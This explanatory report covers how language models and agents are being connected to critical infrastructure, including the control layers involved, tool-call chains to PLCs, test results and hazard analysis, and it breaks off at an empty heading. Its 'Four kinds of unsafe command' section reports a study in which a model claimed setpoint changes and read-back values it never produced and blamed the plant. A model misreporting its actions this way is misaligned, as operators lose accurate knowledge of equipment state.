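# Connecting AI systems to safety-critical infrastructure: how failures arise and who is responsible

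## What does it mean to connect AI to critical infrastructure?

Critical infrastructure is the equipment a society cannot easily do without, such as power grids, water and sewage works, pipelines, large factories and transport networks. Computers have run much of it for decades. They open valves, start pumps and trip circuit breakers according to rules that engineers wrote in advance, so the same readings always produce the same response. In the past few years, the companies that own and supply this equipment have begun to add newer kinds of AI, above all large language models, whose answers can vary from one run to the next. "Connecting AI" to a plant can mean anything from adding a chatbot that looks up maintenance procedures to installing software that changes the pressure in a gas main, and these carry very different risks.

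### The control system, from the bottom up

In a water works that chlorinates drinking water, a sensor measures the chlorine in the pipe and a dosing pump adds more. The pump is an actuator, a device that turns a signal into a physical effect. The sensor and pump both connect to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads its sensors, works through a stored program, sets its outputs, and repeats the cycle, often many times a second. The program compares the chlorine reading with a setpoint, or target value, and speeds up or slows down the pump to keep the chlorine near that value. It also contains interlocks, rules that block an action while a dangerous condition holds. A sensible interlock here would stop dosing whenever no water is flowing.

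A large plant has many programmable logic controllers (PLCs). Staff monitor and command them through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). Idaho National Laboratory's *Artificial Intelligence in Energy Systems* describes the grid's SCADA as the systems for real-time monitoring and control. The systems that serve the whole site, such as the historian, a database of past readings, sit above SCADA. The business network, which handles billing, planning and email, sits above those. Engineers use the term operational technology (OT) for the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment, to distinguish them from office IT.

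The Purdue model is the usual way to describe these layers, which it numbers from 0 to 5. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, gives examples of established and potential AI uses at each level.

| Purdue level | What sits there | Examples of AI use |
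|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, pumps, valves | Source of data for training models |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs and similar devices | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies or balance loads |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA, operator screens | Predictive models that flag early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3: site-wide systems | Historians, production management | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
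| 4 and 5: business networks | Corporate IT | Language models and agents for business processes, combined analysis of OT and IT data |

According to CISA, predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data exported from the plant. At levels 4 and 5, a wrong answer has to pass through a person or another system before it can affect a pump. Harder questions arise when a language model is used at lower levels or gains a connection to them.

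The safety instrumented system is separate from all this, and its value depends on that separation. Its only job is to bring the process to a safe state when a limit is crossed. At the water works, it might be a second chlorine analyser and a shut-off valve, wired to their own controller, that close the dosing line when chlorine reaches a fixed concentration, whatever the ordinary PLC is doing.

### Functional safety and cybersecurity

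Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on control and protection equipment working correctly. Cybersecurity protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and information systems. At a water treatment plant, for example, a safety engineer wants to know what happens if a chlorine sensor sticks at a low reading, while a security engineer wants to know who could change that reading on purpose.

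Safety and security overlap, since an intruder who raises the chlorine setpoint creates a safety hazard even when every pump and valve works correctly. But achieving one does not ensure the other. A language model on a sealed network can recommend too much chlorine without any intruder, and a thief who copies the plant's network diagrams breaches security without immediately hurting anyone. Security teams prefer to patch software quickly, while safety teams are wary of any change that hasn't been retested.

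The word "safety" can also cause confusion. AI companies often use it for a model's general behaviour, such as refusing to help with a crime. In a plant, it means that the equipment does not injure people or damage property. A model can therefore do well by the AI company's measure without any evidence that it is safe in the plant's sense.

### Predictive models, reinforcement learning, language models and agents

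Infrastructure engineers have used statistical models and machine learning for many years. Most of these are predictive models, which learn from past examples and return a number or a category, such as tomorrow's electricity demand or the probability that a transformer will fail. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a review by the company that manages about 90% of the electric load in Texas, describes the decision tree, a common type, as a flowchart of if-then questions about sensor readings and other data. Once engineers have trained such a model and stopped updating it, it normally gives the same output for the same input. They can also check its accuracy by comparing its predictions with what happened, such as a demand forecast with the next day's actual demand.

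Reinforcement learning produces something closer to a controller. The software tries actions, receives rewards or penalties, and learns which action brings the most reward over time in each situation. ERCOT lists battery charging, voltage control and grid frequency control among the possible uses. Such a controller may be hard to interpret, but its job is narrow because its designers fix in advance which measurements it receives and which actions it can take.

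A large language model has no such narrow job. It learns patterns from vast amounts of text and generates an answer one fragment at a time. At each step, it assigns probabilities to the possible next fragments, and the software picks one. Engineers usually build randomness into that pick, which makes the system stochastic, meaning that the same question can produce different answers. Developers can reduce the randomness, but a model that always gives the same answer may repeat the same mistake. ERCOT counts the models' probabilistic nature as a limitation for critical work, along with their sparse training data on power systems and their poor fit with physical principles.

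Some of the errors are mundane. Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* gives the example of a grid engineer who asks which outages affect "COI". The engineer means the California-Oregon Intertie, a major transmission link, but a general chatbot may take it to mean a certificate of insurance. The example is fair, though Khuhro is an executive at OATI, which sells grid software built to avoid such confusions.

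An agent is a language model in a loop that chooses and carries out actions through software tools. Someone gives it a goal. The model then issues a tool call, a structured request that other software executes, and the result is added to the model's input for the next step. Raphson, a grid-study assistant from the US Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI, 2026), is an example. An engineer states an objective, and the assistant drafts a scope of work for approval. It then sets up batches of simulations, fixes simple problems in them, and produces charts and reports. Raphson acts only on simulations and files, but if the simulator were replaced with an interface to SCADA, the same loop could change a setpoint in a real substation.

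### Four degrees of connection

The most important feature of any link is how much stands between the model's output and the equipment. Most links fall into one of four cases, which the water works can illustrate.

**The model advises a person.** For example, it analyzes alarms and trends and alerts the control-room operator that the chlorine sensor is probably drifting. The operator decides what to do and can reject the advice, though bad advice can still lead to a bad decision.

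**The model writes control code.** An engineer asks the model for a new dosing program, reviews the draft, tests it and loads it onto the PLC. From then on, the PLC runs the program without the model and in the same way on every cycle, so any error the review missed repeats until someone notices it.

**The model changes setpoints.** It raises the chlorine target, and the existing PLC brings the chlorine to that level. The PLC's interlocks and limits still apply, but they don't block a target that is within the permitted range and wrong for that day's water.

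**The model acts on equipment directly.** Its output starts the pump or opens the breaker, with no conventional controller choosing the action. The model's speed therefore matters as well as its judgement. CISA cautions that AI systems may not meet the strict timing requirements of operational technology (OT), and that this matters more when they actively control equipment.

Real products don't always fit one category. Software that asks an operator to approve each setpoint change is formally giving advice, but if the operator approves every request within two seconds, the software is in effect controlling the process. A product may also have read-only access to most of a site and write access to a single tank.

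### Who is involved

At least five parties have a hand in a typical project. The developer trains and supplies the AI model. The equipment vendor makes the PLCs, the SCADA software and the other OT products. The integrator connects the model to the control system. The infrastructure owner is the company or public body that runs the plant, grid or fleet, and the control-room operator is the person who supervises the equipment. (The electricity industry also calls companies such as ERCOT "system operators", which invites confusion.)

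One firm may fill several of these roles. OATI supplies both the outage-management software that California's grid company uses and the AI agents that now run inside it. An owner can also acquire AI without meaning to, because equipment vendors increasingly build it into their devices. Some of those devices need an internet connection for the AI to work.

Energy and utility companies disagree about who is responsible when an autonomous AI system produces an unintended outcome. In an S&P Global survey, 36% named the internal technical team that built or deployed the system, 26% primarily held the AI vendor responsible, and 24% spread accountability across technical and business teams. Courts and regulators do not have to assign responsibility the same way.

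### What is in use

Interest in using AI for grid control predates today's AI agents. *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, from CIGRE, the international association for large power systems, drew on a survey from late 2022 to early 2023. The survey had 109 participants from 26 countries, including 58 system operators. CIGRE's working group selected five uses based on maturity and interest, namely renewable energy forecasting, checks on whether the grid would stay stable after a fault, alarm management, visual inspection and congestion management. In 2024 NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, published a white paper on AI in real-time operations. According to the American Public Power Association's summary, NERC saw a surge of research and new products as the power system was growing more complex.

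By August 2025 ERCOT had two forecasting tools in service. One predicts how much charge the batteries on the Texas grid will hold, and the other the demand of large flexible loads, which are big customers that can vary their consumption. Both update hourly and forecast two hours, a day and a week ahead. They average the results of seven machine-learning models, with an additional neural network for some extreme weather. A third tool, for catching faulty market prices, was still in development. The rule-based check it is meant to replace could leave some problems undetected for more than six months. The same review mentioned language models only as a potential tool, including for advising operators during emergencies.

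Other deployed systems also do not control equipment directly. The Californian utility PG&E runs more than 650 high-definition cameras, and AI software analyses their images for wildfire risk, according to T&D World's *How AI Is Reinventing the Grid, One Algorithm at a Time*. PJM, which runs the grid across a large part of the eastern United States, uses a tool called HyperQ to review applications from new power plants. In *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, PJM's strategy chief, Khan (2026), wrote that the company was "not talking about autonomous operation of the grid".

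The clearest case of language-model agents in production comes from the California Independent System Operator (CAISO). Power companies must ask CAISO before they take a line or generator out of service, and its staff must check every request. The *California ISO 2025 Year in Review* records the start of a pilot that applied language models to this work. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan of CAISO wrote in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* that the models' suggestions would remain advisory. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* reported that staff tested the four agents one at a time because AI systems can hallucinate, or produce plausible but false answers.

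The system was live by the time of a 2026 industry panel. Khuhro reports that it analyses more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night, for a review process that takes analysts roughly 40 hours per outage day. Reviewers see the evidence behind each recommendation and make the final decision. These figures come from the supplier and measure speed. Khuhro doesn't give the rate of missed or false warnings, which a safety engineer would ask for first.

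Much else is still at the demonstration or research stage. EPRI offers a free test version of an alarm assistant that answers plain-English questions while keeping operational data separate from the language model. EPRI claims in its slides that the assistant's guardrails eliminate hallucinations, which is a strong claim for a demonstrator whose early online version covered a single substation. Larson (2026) reported in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Department of Energy is funding tools to support grid operators in real time.

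Surveys suggest that AI is spreading quickly but unevenly. Cisco's *2026 State of Industrial AI Report for Utilities* (2026), based on 1,000 operational leaders in 19 countries, described 2025 as a year of experiments for many organizations and predicted that many projects would reach production in 2026. Cisco sells networking equipment to utilities. In an S&P Global survey, energy and utility firms classed 37% of the AI initiatives they had begun in the past year as successfully deployed and 34% as terminated, including 9% that they shut down after deployment. The terminated share across all industries was 26%.

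Forecasting and maintenance planning are still the most common uses of AI among utilities. Wilden (2026) reported in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* that uneven or unauditable outputs hold back wider use. New York regulators are auditing utilities' use of AI, as Walton (2026) reported in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*. Utilities there use AI for tasks including inspections, outage modelling and customer service, according to King (2026) in *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*.

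It is harder to establish how far AI has moved beyond giving advice. Verdantix's *Market Insight* finds that adoption in real-time autonomous grid control is still limited. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, describes a faster shift: early adopters are putting AI into the control loop, and some are exploring agents for mining and for battery, solar and wind farms. Lee heads Dragos, an industrial security company that can see into many plants but also has a product to sell, and gives no names or numbers for these projects. Both accounts may be right, since Verdantix describes the grid and Lee describes early adopters across several industries. The named deployments above are all in electricity, and none gives a language model control of equipment. The evidence for factories comes largely from suppliers and surveys, and there is even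 less for water works.

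## How does a model's output become a physical action?

A language model produces text. Before a pump can respond, a chain of ordinary software has to turn that text into a number in a controller's memory. Researchers have built this chain on test benches, in simulation and on at least one industrial machine, so its parts are well documented, although the named deployments at power companies use the model's output only as advice.

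### A water works with an assistant

Suppose the owner of the water works with the chlorine pump gives the control-room operator an assistant that takes requests typed in plain English. The assistant can read the chlorine level, the water flow and the pump's status, but it can change only the chlorine setpoint. The PLC still runs the pump.

The setpoint is 0.5 milligrams per litre (mg/L). This is realistic, since water enters the simulated network in *Optimizing Chlorination in Water Distribution Systems via Surrogate-assisted Neuroevolution* (2026) with 0.4 to 0.6 mg/L of chlorine. The other figures are illustrative. The PLC accepts any setpoint from 0.2 to 2.0 mg/L, its interlock stops dosing when no water flows, and the separate safety system closes the dosing line at 4.0 mg/L.

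Published designs divide the work similarly. In *WaterAdmin* (2026), language-model agents set target pressures and tank levels for a water network, and a separate machine-learning model chooses the pump speeds and valve positions. *Scientific capabilities and deployment sustainability of small-scale LLMs in biological wastewater treatment* (2026) proposes language-model advice on tasks such as chemical dosing, but leaves the final settings to conventional controllers.

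### From a typed sentence to a faster pump

The operator types "Raise the chlorine target by 0.1". The assistant's software adds this sentence to a system prompt, the standing instructions sent to the model with every request. *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface* (Hofmann, Piechulek and colleagues, 2025) presents a design for a spoken or typed machine interface in which the prompt contains login details and the name, address and data type of each of the machine's variables. The model has no other description of the equipment. If an engineer has entered a wrong address, the model can interpret the request correctly and still change the wrong variable.

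The model then generates a tool call, which names the tool ("adjust"), the setting to change (the chlorine setpoint) and the amount (+0.1). As Xia explains in *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026), other software can parse a model's text into the structured format the next component needs. That software can reject a call with a missing argument, or with a word where a number belongs. It cannot determine whether the operator meant +0.1 or −0.1, because both are correctly formatted.

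The call goes to the program that holds the tools, often a server built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). The MCP documentation requires servers to validate every input, control access and limit the rate of calls, but only recommends that a person be able to refuse a call. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warns in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) that the protocol cannot enforce its own security principles and that many implementations omit authentication.

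The protocol also does not ensure that repeating a request is harmless. If the software executes "set the target to 0.6" twice, the target is still 0.6 mg/L, but executing "raise the target by 0.1" twice raises it by 0.2, to 0.7.

The tool reaches the PLC through OPC UA, a communication standard that lets industrial equipment from different makers exchange data. The tool acts as the client and the PLC runs the server. The tool reads the current setpoint, adds 0.1 so that the model doesn't have to do the arithmetic, and sends the server a request to write 0.6. Under the OPC Foundation's *5.11.4 Write*, the part of the standard that covers writes, the server rejects the request if the address does not exist, the user lacks permission or the data type is wrong. It rejects a number for being too large only if somebody has defined a limit, so without one it would accept 6.0 as well as 0.6. If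 a client sends several values at once, some may succeed while others fail, and the client then has to undo the partial change itself.

The PLC reads the new setpoint on its next cycle. Its program applies limits, so it would reject 6.0 mg/L but accept 1.8. It normally receives no indication of whether a person or a model chose the number. The PLC then raises its output to the pump, the pump turns faster, and some time later more chlorine reaches the sensor.

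The last step is the read-back, in which the tool reads the setpoint again and the model tells the operator that the target is now 0.6 mg/L. This confirms that the number arrived, but only the chlorine sensor or a measurement at the pump can confirm that the pump sped up. Even the arrival can be uncertain. The OPC Foundation provides a separate success code for when a value has reached an intermediate system but the server cannot tell whether the device received it. Some designs send every write through a single checked path that includes the read-back, as at the dry-room test plant in *Narrow and Deep* (2026).

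### Fifty commands to a Siemens controller

Hofmann and colleagues at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg measured how often a model gets its part of this chain right. Their test bench was a Siemens S7-1500 PLC with four variables: a motor speed, a temperature and two text fields. They connected five models to it, none trained for the task. GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano are OpenAI's proprietary models, while gpt-oss:20b and Qwen3:32b ran on the researchers' own hardware. Each model had separate tools to read a variable, write a fixed value and adjust a value by an amount or a percentage.

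Another OpenAI model, GPT-5 Chat, generated 50 commands, which the researchers reviewed. Fifteen commands changed one variable, fifteen changed two, ten changed three and ten changed all four. After each command, the researchers logged all the variables and counted the command as correct only if every affected variable was right. They did not penalise a model again when an early mistake made a later value wrong.

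| Model | Correct, out of 50 | Wrong sign | Tool run twice | Verb misread | Wrong tool behaviour | Asked for confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48 (96%) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 49 (98%) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5 nano | 48 (96%) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| gpt-oss:20b | 45 (90%) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3:32b | 45 (90%) | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(GPT-5 has three errors for two failed commands because the study lists one command under two kinds of error.)

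The most common mistake was a lost minus sign. When told to reduce the speed by 10, GPT-5 passed 10 to the adjust tool instead of −10, and the speed setting went up. Qwen3:32b applied an increase of 20 twice, for a total of 40. GPT-5 nano treated "Drop motorspeed 5" as an instruction to set the speed to 5. Shorter commands caused errors as well as long ones; for example, GPT-5 and gpt-oss:20b both failed on the first command in the sequence.

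Fourteen of the 15 failures left a wrong value in the controller. The calls behind the examples above were all well formed, so a check on data types or permissions would have let them through. In the remaining case, GPT-5 mini asked the user to confirm its interpretation, which the researchers scored as an error because they wanted direct execution. At a waterworks, a question would be much better than a wrong dose. By that standard, GPT-5 mini made no harmful mistake in the test, but 50 commands are too few to expect the same in daily use.

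Better tools might prevent some of these errors. Separate "raise" and "lower" functions that accept only positive numbers would remove the need for a minus sign, which a model can forget. Newer models may also make fewer errors, since the GPT-5 versions date from August 2025. But the bench had no software between the model and the controller to check whether a requested value was sensible before writing it. Hofmann and colleagues mention safety levels and human approval as possible additions but tested neither.

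They then moved the interface to an industrial machine on which a robot arm sprays a polymer coating onto bundles of wire. The operator speaks, mostly in German. One model transcribes the speech, a small language model (Qwen3-VL-8B) chooses the tool calls, and another model reads the answer aloud. All three models run locally on a single graphics processor. When the operator asks to start the process at 20% higher speed, the language model makes two calls, one that adjusts the speed and one that writes the words "Apply Coating" into a variable. The PLC matches those words to the name of a stored routine and sends the job to the robot.

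While the robot works, the same language model drafts the spoken reply from the results of the tool calls. The operator can therefore hear that the process has started before the machine has finished the job or failed at it. However, a feedback variable lets the model read fault messages from the PLC. The model can also look up each parameter's minimum and maximum, but the study describes no check that keeps the model within those limits. The study also gives no accuracy figures for this machine, whose language model was not among the five on the test bench.

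### Letting the model call only predefined functions

With the "Apply Coating" command, the model chose the routine, but engineers had already decided what the robot would do in it. Skill-based control, a more cautious design, applies this to everything the machine can do. Engineers define a set of functions, or skills, and the model can use only those.

*LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (Köhle, Anicic and colleagues, 2026) tests this in a simulated factory where six modules around a conveyor belt place wooden blocks on plates. Each module has a few OPC UA functions, such as moving a plate, inserting a block or inspecting the product, and an MCP server presents them to the model as tools. The model never handles the address of a variable. Another program hides any function that is not physically possible at that moment, so the inspection tool appears only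 once a plate is in the inspection module. At the water works, the equivalent would be a single function for changing the chlorine setpoint, hidden from the model whenever dosing is off.

The researchers ran nine production tasks ten times each with the open-weight model Gemma4:31B. They compared a single agent, a group of agents under a coordinator, and a group that exchanged messages without a coordinator. All three arrangements completed every run of the five routine tasks. Across all nine tasks, the single agent and the group without a coordinator each succeeded in 93% of runs, and the group with a coordinator succeeded in 87%.

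Most failures occurred in tasks with hidden faults or defective parts. In one task, a conveyor section falsely reported that it had moved a plate. The coordinated group found another route in all ten runs, the uncoordinated group in five and the single agent in four. Restricting the model to approved functions does not help here, because the function was approved but its report was false. The restriction also does not rule out a poor choice among approved functions. In another task, where one module held only defective blocks, the coordinated group usually kept assembling and inspecting until it ran out of time, and finished only two of ten runs.

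Köhle and colleagues suggest taking the model out of live operation altogether. Agents would work out a production sequence in the simulator, and an engineer would review it before it went to the physical machines.

### When the model writes the controller's program

Engineers already use models this way to draft PLC programs. The PLC later runs the program without the model, so the model's variability affects only the draft. The engineer also has time to check for errors before the program controls equipment. There are three main ways to check the program.

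A compiler translates the program into a form the PLC can run and catches malformed statements, unknown names and mismatched data types. Formal checking uses mathematics to search for any sequence of inputs that would violate a stated property, such as "the dosing pump never runs while the flow is zero". It covers only the properties that someone thought to write down. CERN's tool for formal checking, PLCverif, has been in production use since 2019, according to *ESBMC-Arduino* (2026). Simulation runs a test copy of the program on chosen inputs and compares its outputs with the expected ones, so it can miss errors that only other inputs would trigger.

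Compiling is the easiest of the three, and it is weak evidence that a program works correctly. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 301 programming tasks in Structured Text, a common PLC language, comparing each program's outputs with those of a reference program after every cycle. Across four ways of prompting the models, 84% of attempts compiled but only 72% behaved correctly, so about one in seven of the programs that compiled was wrong. GPT-5.5 did best of the eight when asked directly for a program, with 97% of its attempts compiling and 84% behaving correctly. The tasks were small, with a median of 29 lines. On tasks whose reference program exceeded 80 lines, fewer than half of the directly generated programs passed.

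Some errors appear only briefly. In one task, a program had to shift four stored bits along by one place each time a signal arrived. GPT-4o's version overwrote the first bit before copying it, so the new value spread to all four places at once. The program compiled and ran to the end, but its outputs were wrong for two cycles in the middle, which may be long enough to open a valve on a real machine. A reset then cleared the wrong values, so the final outputs were correct. A test that checked only the final outputs would have passed 98 of the 157 faulty programs that Chen and colleagues examined.

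Models write better code when test results are fed back to them. *SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reviews each draft against the written requirement, compiles it, runs a test copy with forced inputs and sends any failure back to the model for repair. Every edit invalidates the earlier test results. On 117 self-contained tasks, an average of 73% of the programs passed a formal check, which required at least 80% of the stated properties to hold. On 65 harder tasks, where the code had to work inside an existing plant project, the system scored an average of 52 out of 100 for matching the reference program's outputs, compared with 31 for the best rival system. The score excluded alarm and fault outputs, which a safety engineer would want to see first.

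The formal checker also produced no verdict for any of the 174 properties of programs that contained a standard timer. A chlorine-dosing program would probably need timers, for instance to wait for a new dose to reach the sensor, so its engineers would have to rely more on running the program to test it.

In one of the plant tasks, a coking refinery's controller had to use a setpoint of 500 when flow was low and 2500 when a transmitter failed. The draft code compiled but used 2500 in both cases. The system found the error by running the code with a forced low-flow signal, and the model then corrected the code.

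The robot maker KUKA uses a version of this system in its engineering software. According to internal project reports, it reduced PLC development time by an average of 45%, though the team behind that figure includes KUKA staff. *Spec2Control* (2025) generates control diagrams from written plant descriptions and covers equipment more similar to that in the water works, including the disinfection stage of a wastewater plant. According to Kersting and Benndorf's *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (2026), it made 98.6% of the required connections correctly across 65 test cases. Correct connections do not guarantee that the equipment will behave correctly over time.

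### Four levels of access in the Mitsubishi copilot

Kersting and Benndorf, of the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB-INA, built a programming assistant for Mitsubishi Electric's iQ-R controllers that takes the engineer from a first question to a running machine. It has four levels of access:

1. **Advice.** The model answers questions in text and calls no tools.
2. **Code.** It displays a program in the chat when the engineer asks for one.
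3. **Compilation.** The engineer sends the program to the compiler and gets back its error messages.
4. **Deployment.** The engineer explicitly confirms that the program should go to the PLC.

The model cannot move itself up a level. Each tool action needs the engineer's approval, so an exchange that starts as a question cannot change the plant without a deliberate decision.

The demonstration plant sorts chrome, red and black metal discs into boxes. The assistant had the plant's list of signals, its variable names and its existing programs, but the researchers also had to explain where the disc magazines stood, which way the belt ran and what order the pushers came in. The assistant then wrote a new sorting sequence, which the engineer compiled and deployed. It has run on this one plant, and a quantitative evaluation is still to come.

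The four levels go straight from compiling to deployment. In the published example, the engineer confirms that the program should run with only one test result, a successful compilation. That may be acceptable when the worst result is a red disc in the wrong box. Kersting and Benndorf acknowledge that judging whether the code works correctly requires tests with real controller hardware or expert review. For a chlorine program, those tests or that review would have to come between the third and fourth levels.

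## How can the system fail when every part works as designed?

Some of the errors in the tests above were plain mistakes, such as a lost minus sign. But a connected system can also cause harm when the sensor is accurate, the PLC follows its program and the model gives a reasonable answer to the question it received. Safety engineers studied this kind of accident long before anyone connected language models to infrastructure.

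### Accidents without a broken part

In *Engineering a Safer World*, Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, calls accidents in which every part works as designed "component interaction accidents". Her best-known example is the Mars Polar Lander. The spacecraft's legs normally produced false signals in their sensors as they unfolded during the descent. The software interpreted these signals as a landing, as its specification required, and shut down the engines. The lander was still 40 metres above the surface, according to the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018). The legs and the software both met their requirements, but the software was not required to ignore the false signals.

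Leveson and Thomas also describe a case from the car ferries of Washington State. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When the ferries moved, the device disabled the rental cars on board, as designed, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

In engineering, a part fails when it doesn't meet its requirements. A language model's requirements tend to be minimal, so it can cause harm in many ways without failing. If the chlorine assistant only has to return a setpoint within the PLC's limits, it can return one that adds far too much chlorine and still meet its requirements.

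Traditional hazard analysis divides a plant into parts, estimates how often each part fails and combines the estimates. This assumes that failures are random, which Leveson and Thomas argue is not true of software or people. A language model's output varies at random, but its mistakes can persist when it tries again. In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) had two OpenAI models propose responses to faults in a simulated mixing unit and a simulated chemical reactor. Other software tested each proposal in simulation and sent rejected ones back to the model. When the reactor's cooling valve stuck nearly closed, GPT-4o-mini succeeded in four of ten runs. In the other six, its first proposal was wrong and none of its retries fixed it. Asking the same model again is therefore a poor substitute for an independent second check.

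### Four kinds of unsafe command

Leveson's alternative is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Analysts first list the losses they want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. They then diagram who or what controls each process and what feedback each controller receives. Next, they look for commands that would be unsafe in some situations, and finally for why a controller might issue them.

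A command can be unsafe in four ways: the controller doesn't give it when it is needed, gives it when it is dangerous, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applies it for too long or too short a time. Leveson and Thomas illustrate these with an aircraft's automatic brakes. A brake command is essential after landing but dangerous during take-off, so analysts must state the context in which a command is unsafe.

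At the water works, both too much and too little chlorine are hazardous. *Optimizing Chlorination in Water Distribution Systems via Surrogate-assisted Neuroevolution* notes that chlorine controls microbes, but many jurisdictions limit how much may remain in the water.

| Kind of unsafe command | Example at the chlorine pump |
|---|---|
| Not given | Dirty water uses up the chlorine, and the model leaves the setpoint alone |
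| Wrongly given | The model raises the setpoint because of a low reading, but a technician has the sensor in a calibration fluid |
| Wrong time or order | The model starts the pump before water is flowing |
| Wrong duration | The model raises the dose for a batch of dirty water and keeps it high after clean water returns |

The PLC's interlock should block the third example, but the example stays on the list because STPA is a worst-case method and the interlock may not work. The fourth kind applies only to commands that continue over time. If the pump took separate "start" and "stop" commands, the same overdose would count as a "stop" that came too late.

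Vyas and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini gave commands it shouldn't have when the main pump of the simulated mixing unit was degraded. It turned on every device it was supposed to, but it often turned on the main pump as well. Of its 184 activations in that scenario, 71 were wrong. Neither model omitted a required activation in any of the mixing-unit tests, so an owner who checked only for missing commands would have found no errors.

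In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim of the Korea Institute of Energy Research let language models adjust setpoints on a real plant that dries and conditions the air in a test chamber. In one temperature run, a model reported five setpoint changes during a period of 3 hours and 10 minutes in which it issued no commands. Four of those reports included values supposedly read back from the plant. Twice, the model reported that the setpoint had not moved and attributed this to the plant.

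According to Leveson and Thomas, comparisons with older methods show that STPA finds all the accident scenarios those methods find and many more, at lower cost. Leveson developed STPA, so this claim comes partly from the method's inventor. STPA can show that a late command is dangerous, but not how often to expect one, because it doesn't produce probabilities. It can be used on equipment that is already running, as *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) points out, so an owner need not wait for the next rebuild.

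### When the same words need opposite answers

A model may wrongly give a command because it lacks the fact that determines whether the command is safe. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) introduces a test for this, called an answerability audit.

The main example is an operator who types "set machine speed to 100 RPM". The machine has a light curtain, a row of light beams that detects a person reaching in. The same typed command is allowed if the curtain is clear and the other safety conditions hold, but the machine must stay still if something is blocking a beam.

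No model can reliably get both cases right from the words alone. A model that always gives the same answer to the same words is wrong in one of the two cases. If the model instead answers at random, giving the answer "allow" with probability *q*, it is right with probability *q* when the curtain is clear and 1 − *q* when it is blocked. The expected number of correct answers is *q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 out of 2, whatever the value of *q*. Improving on this requires more information, which neither better training nor a larger model provides.

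The audit therefore tests each command in two machine states that require opposite answers, and counts the pair as correct only if the model gets both answers right. Taukoor and colleagues built 15 pairs from three systems: a filling station, a mixing tank and a safety door. In 12 of the pairs, a single value differed between the two states, such as whether a door was locked or how full the tank was. They tested four open-weight models, first with the command alone, then with the safety rules added, and finally with the machine's current state as well. They asked each question five times and scored the most frequent answer. The raw accuracy in the table covers a larger set of 50 cases that includes the pairs.

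| Model | Pairs correct: command only | Pairs correct: with rules | Pairs correct: with rules and state | Raw accuracy: command only | Raw accuracy: with rules and state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 17 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 29 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 11 of 15 | 18 of 50 | 43 of 50 |
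| Mistral Small 24B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 33 of 50 | 48 of 50 |

The model answered the three correct pairs without machine state by luck, since it received identical text twice in each pair and happened to give different majority answers.

Raw accuracy would have misled a buyer. Given only the command, Mistral Small 24B denied every command and got 33 of 50 cases right, while Mistral 7B allowed every command and got 17 right. The larger model scored higher only because 33 of the cases were unsafe. If 33 had been safe instead, the ranking would have reversed. Llama 3.1 8B shows the same problem when given all the information. It got 34 cases right, six more than Mistral 7B, but got no complete pairs right because it denied 94% of the commands.

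The researchers also swapped the two states in each pair, which reversed the correct answers. Mistral Small 24B then answered both cases correctly in 14 pairs, Qwen in 11, Mistral 7B in four and Llama in one. The models that did well were therefore using the values themselves, although this doesn't show whether they were reasoning or matching patterns.

Giving a model the rules without the machine's state helps with some commands. When Mistral 7B received the permitted ranges, it denied 32 of 35 out-of-range commands, up from eight. The limit is enough to reject a request for 6.0 mg/L of chlorine, which is wrong in every state, but a request for 0.6 mg/L may be right or wrong depending on what is happening in the plant.

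The scores are weak evidence of how reliable models are in general. All four models are small, and the researchers wrote the commands themselves. Only the filling station's rules came from a real PLC program. Nobody executed a command, even in simulation, and the state values were always complete and up to date. The models also had to answer "allow" or "deny", whereas a sensible product would let them ask for more information. A program that applied the rules got all 15 pairs right, but those same rules had defined the correct answers. Larger models would probably do better in the columns with machine state, but the proof still holds for them when the state is missing.

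The chlorine assistant receives live readings, but it can't tell a real shortage from a sensor in calibration fluid if both produce a reading of 0.2 mg/L. A technician's work order may show which it is, but nobody connected the work order to the assistant. Even a complete set of readings describes the plant only as it was when the software collected them, and a person can step into the light curtain while the model is still generating its answer.

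### When the answer arrives late

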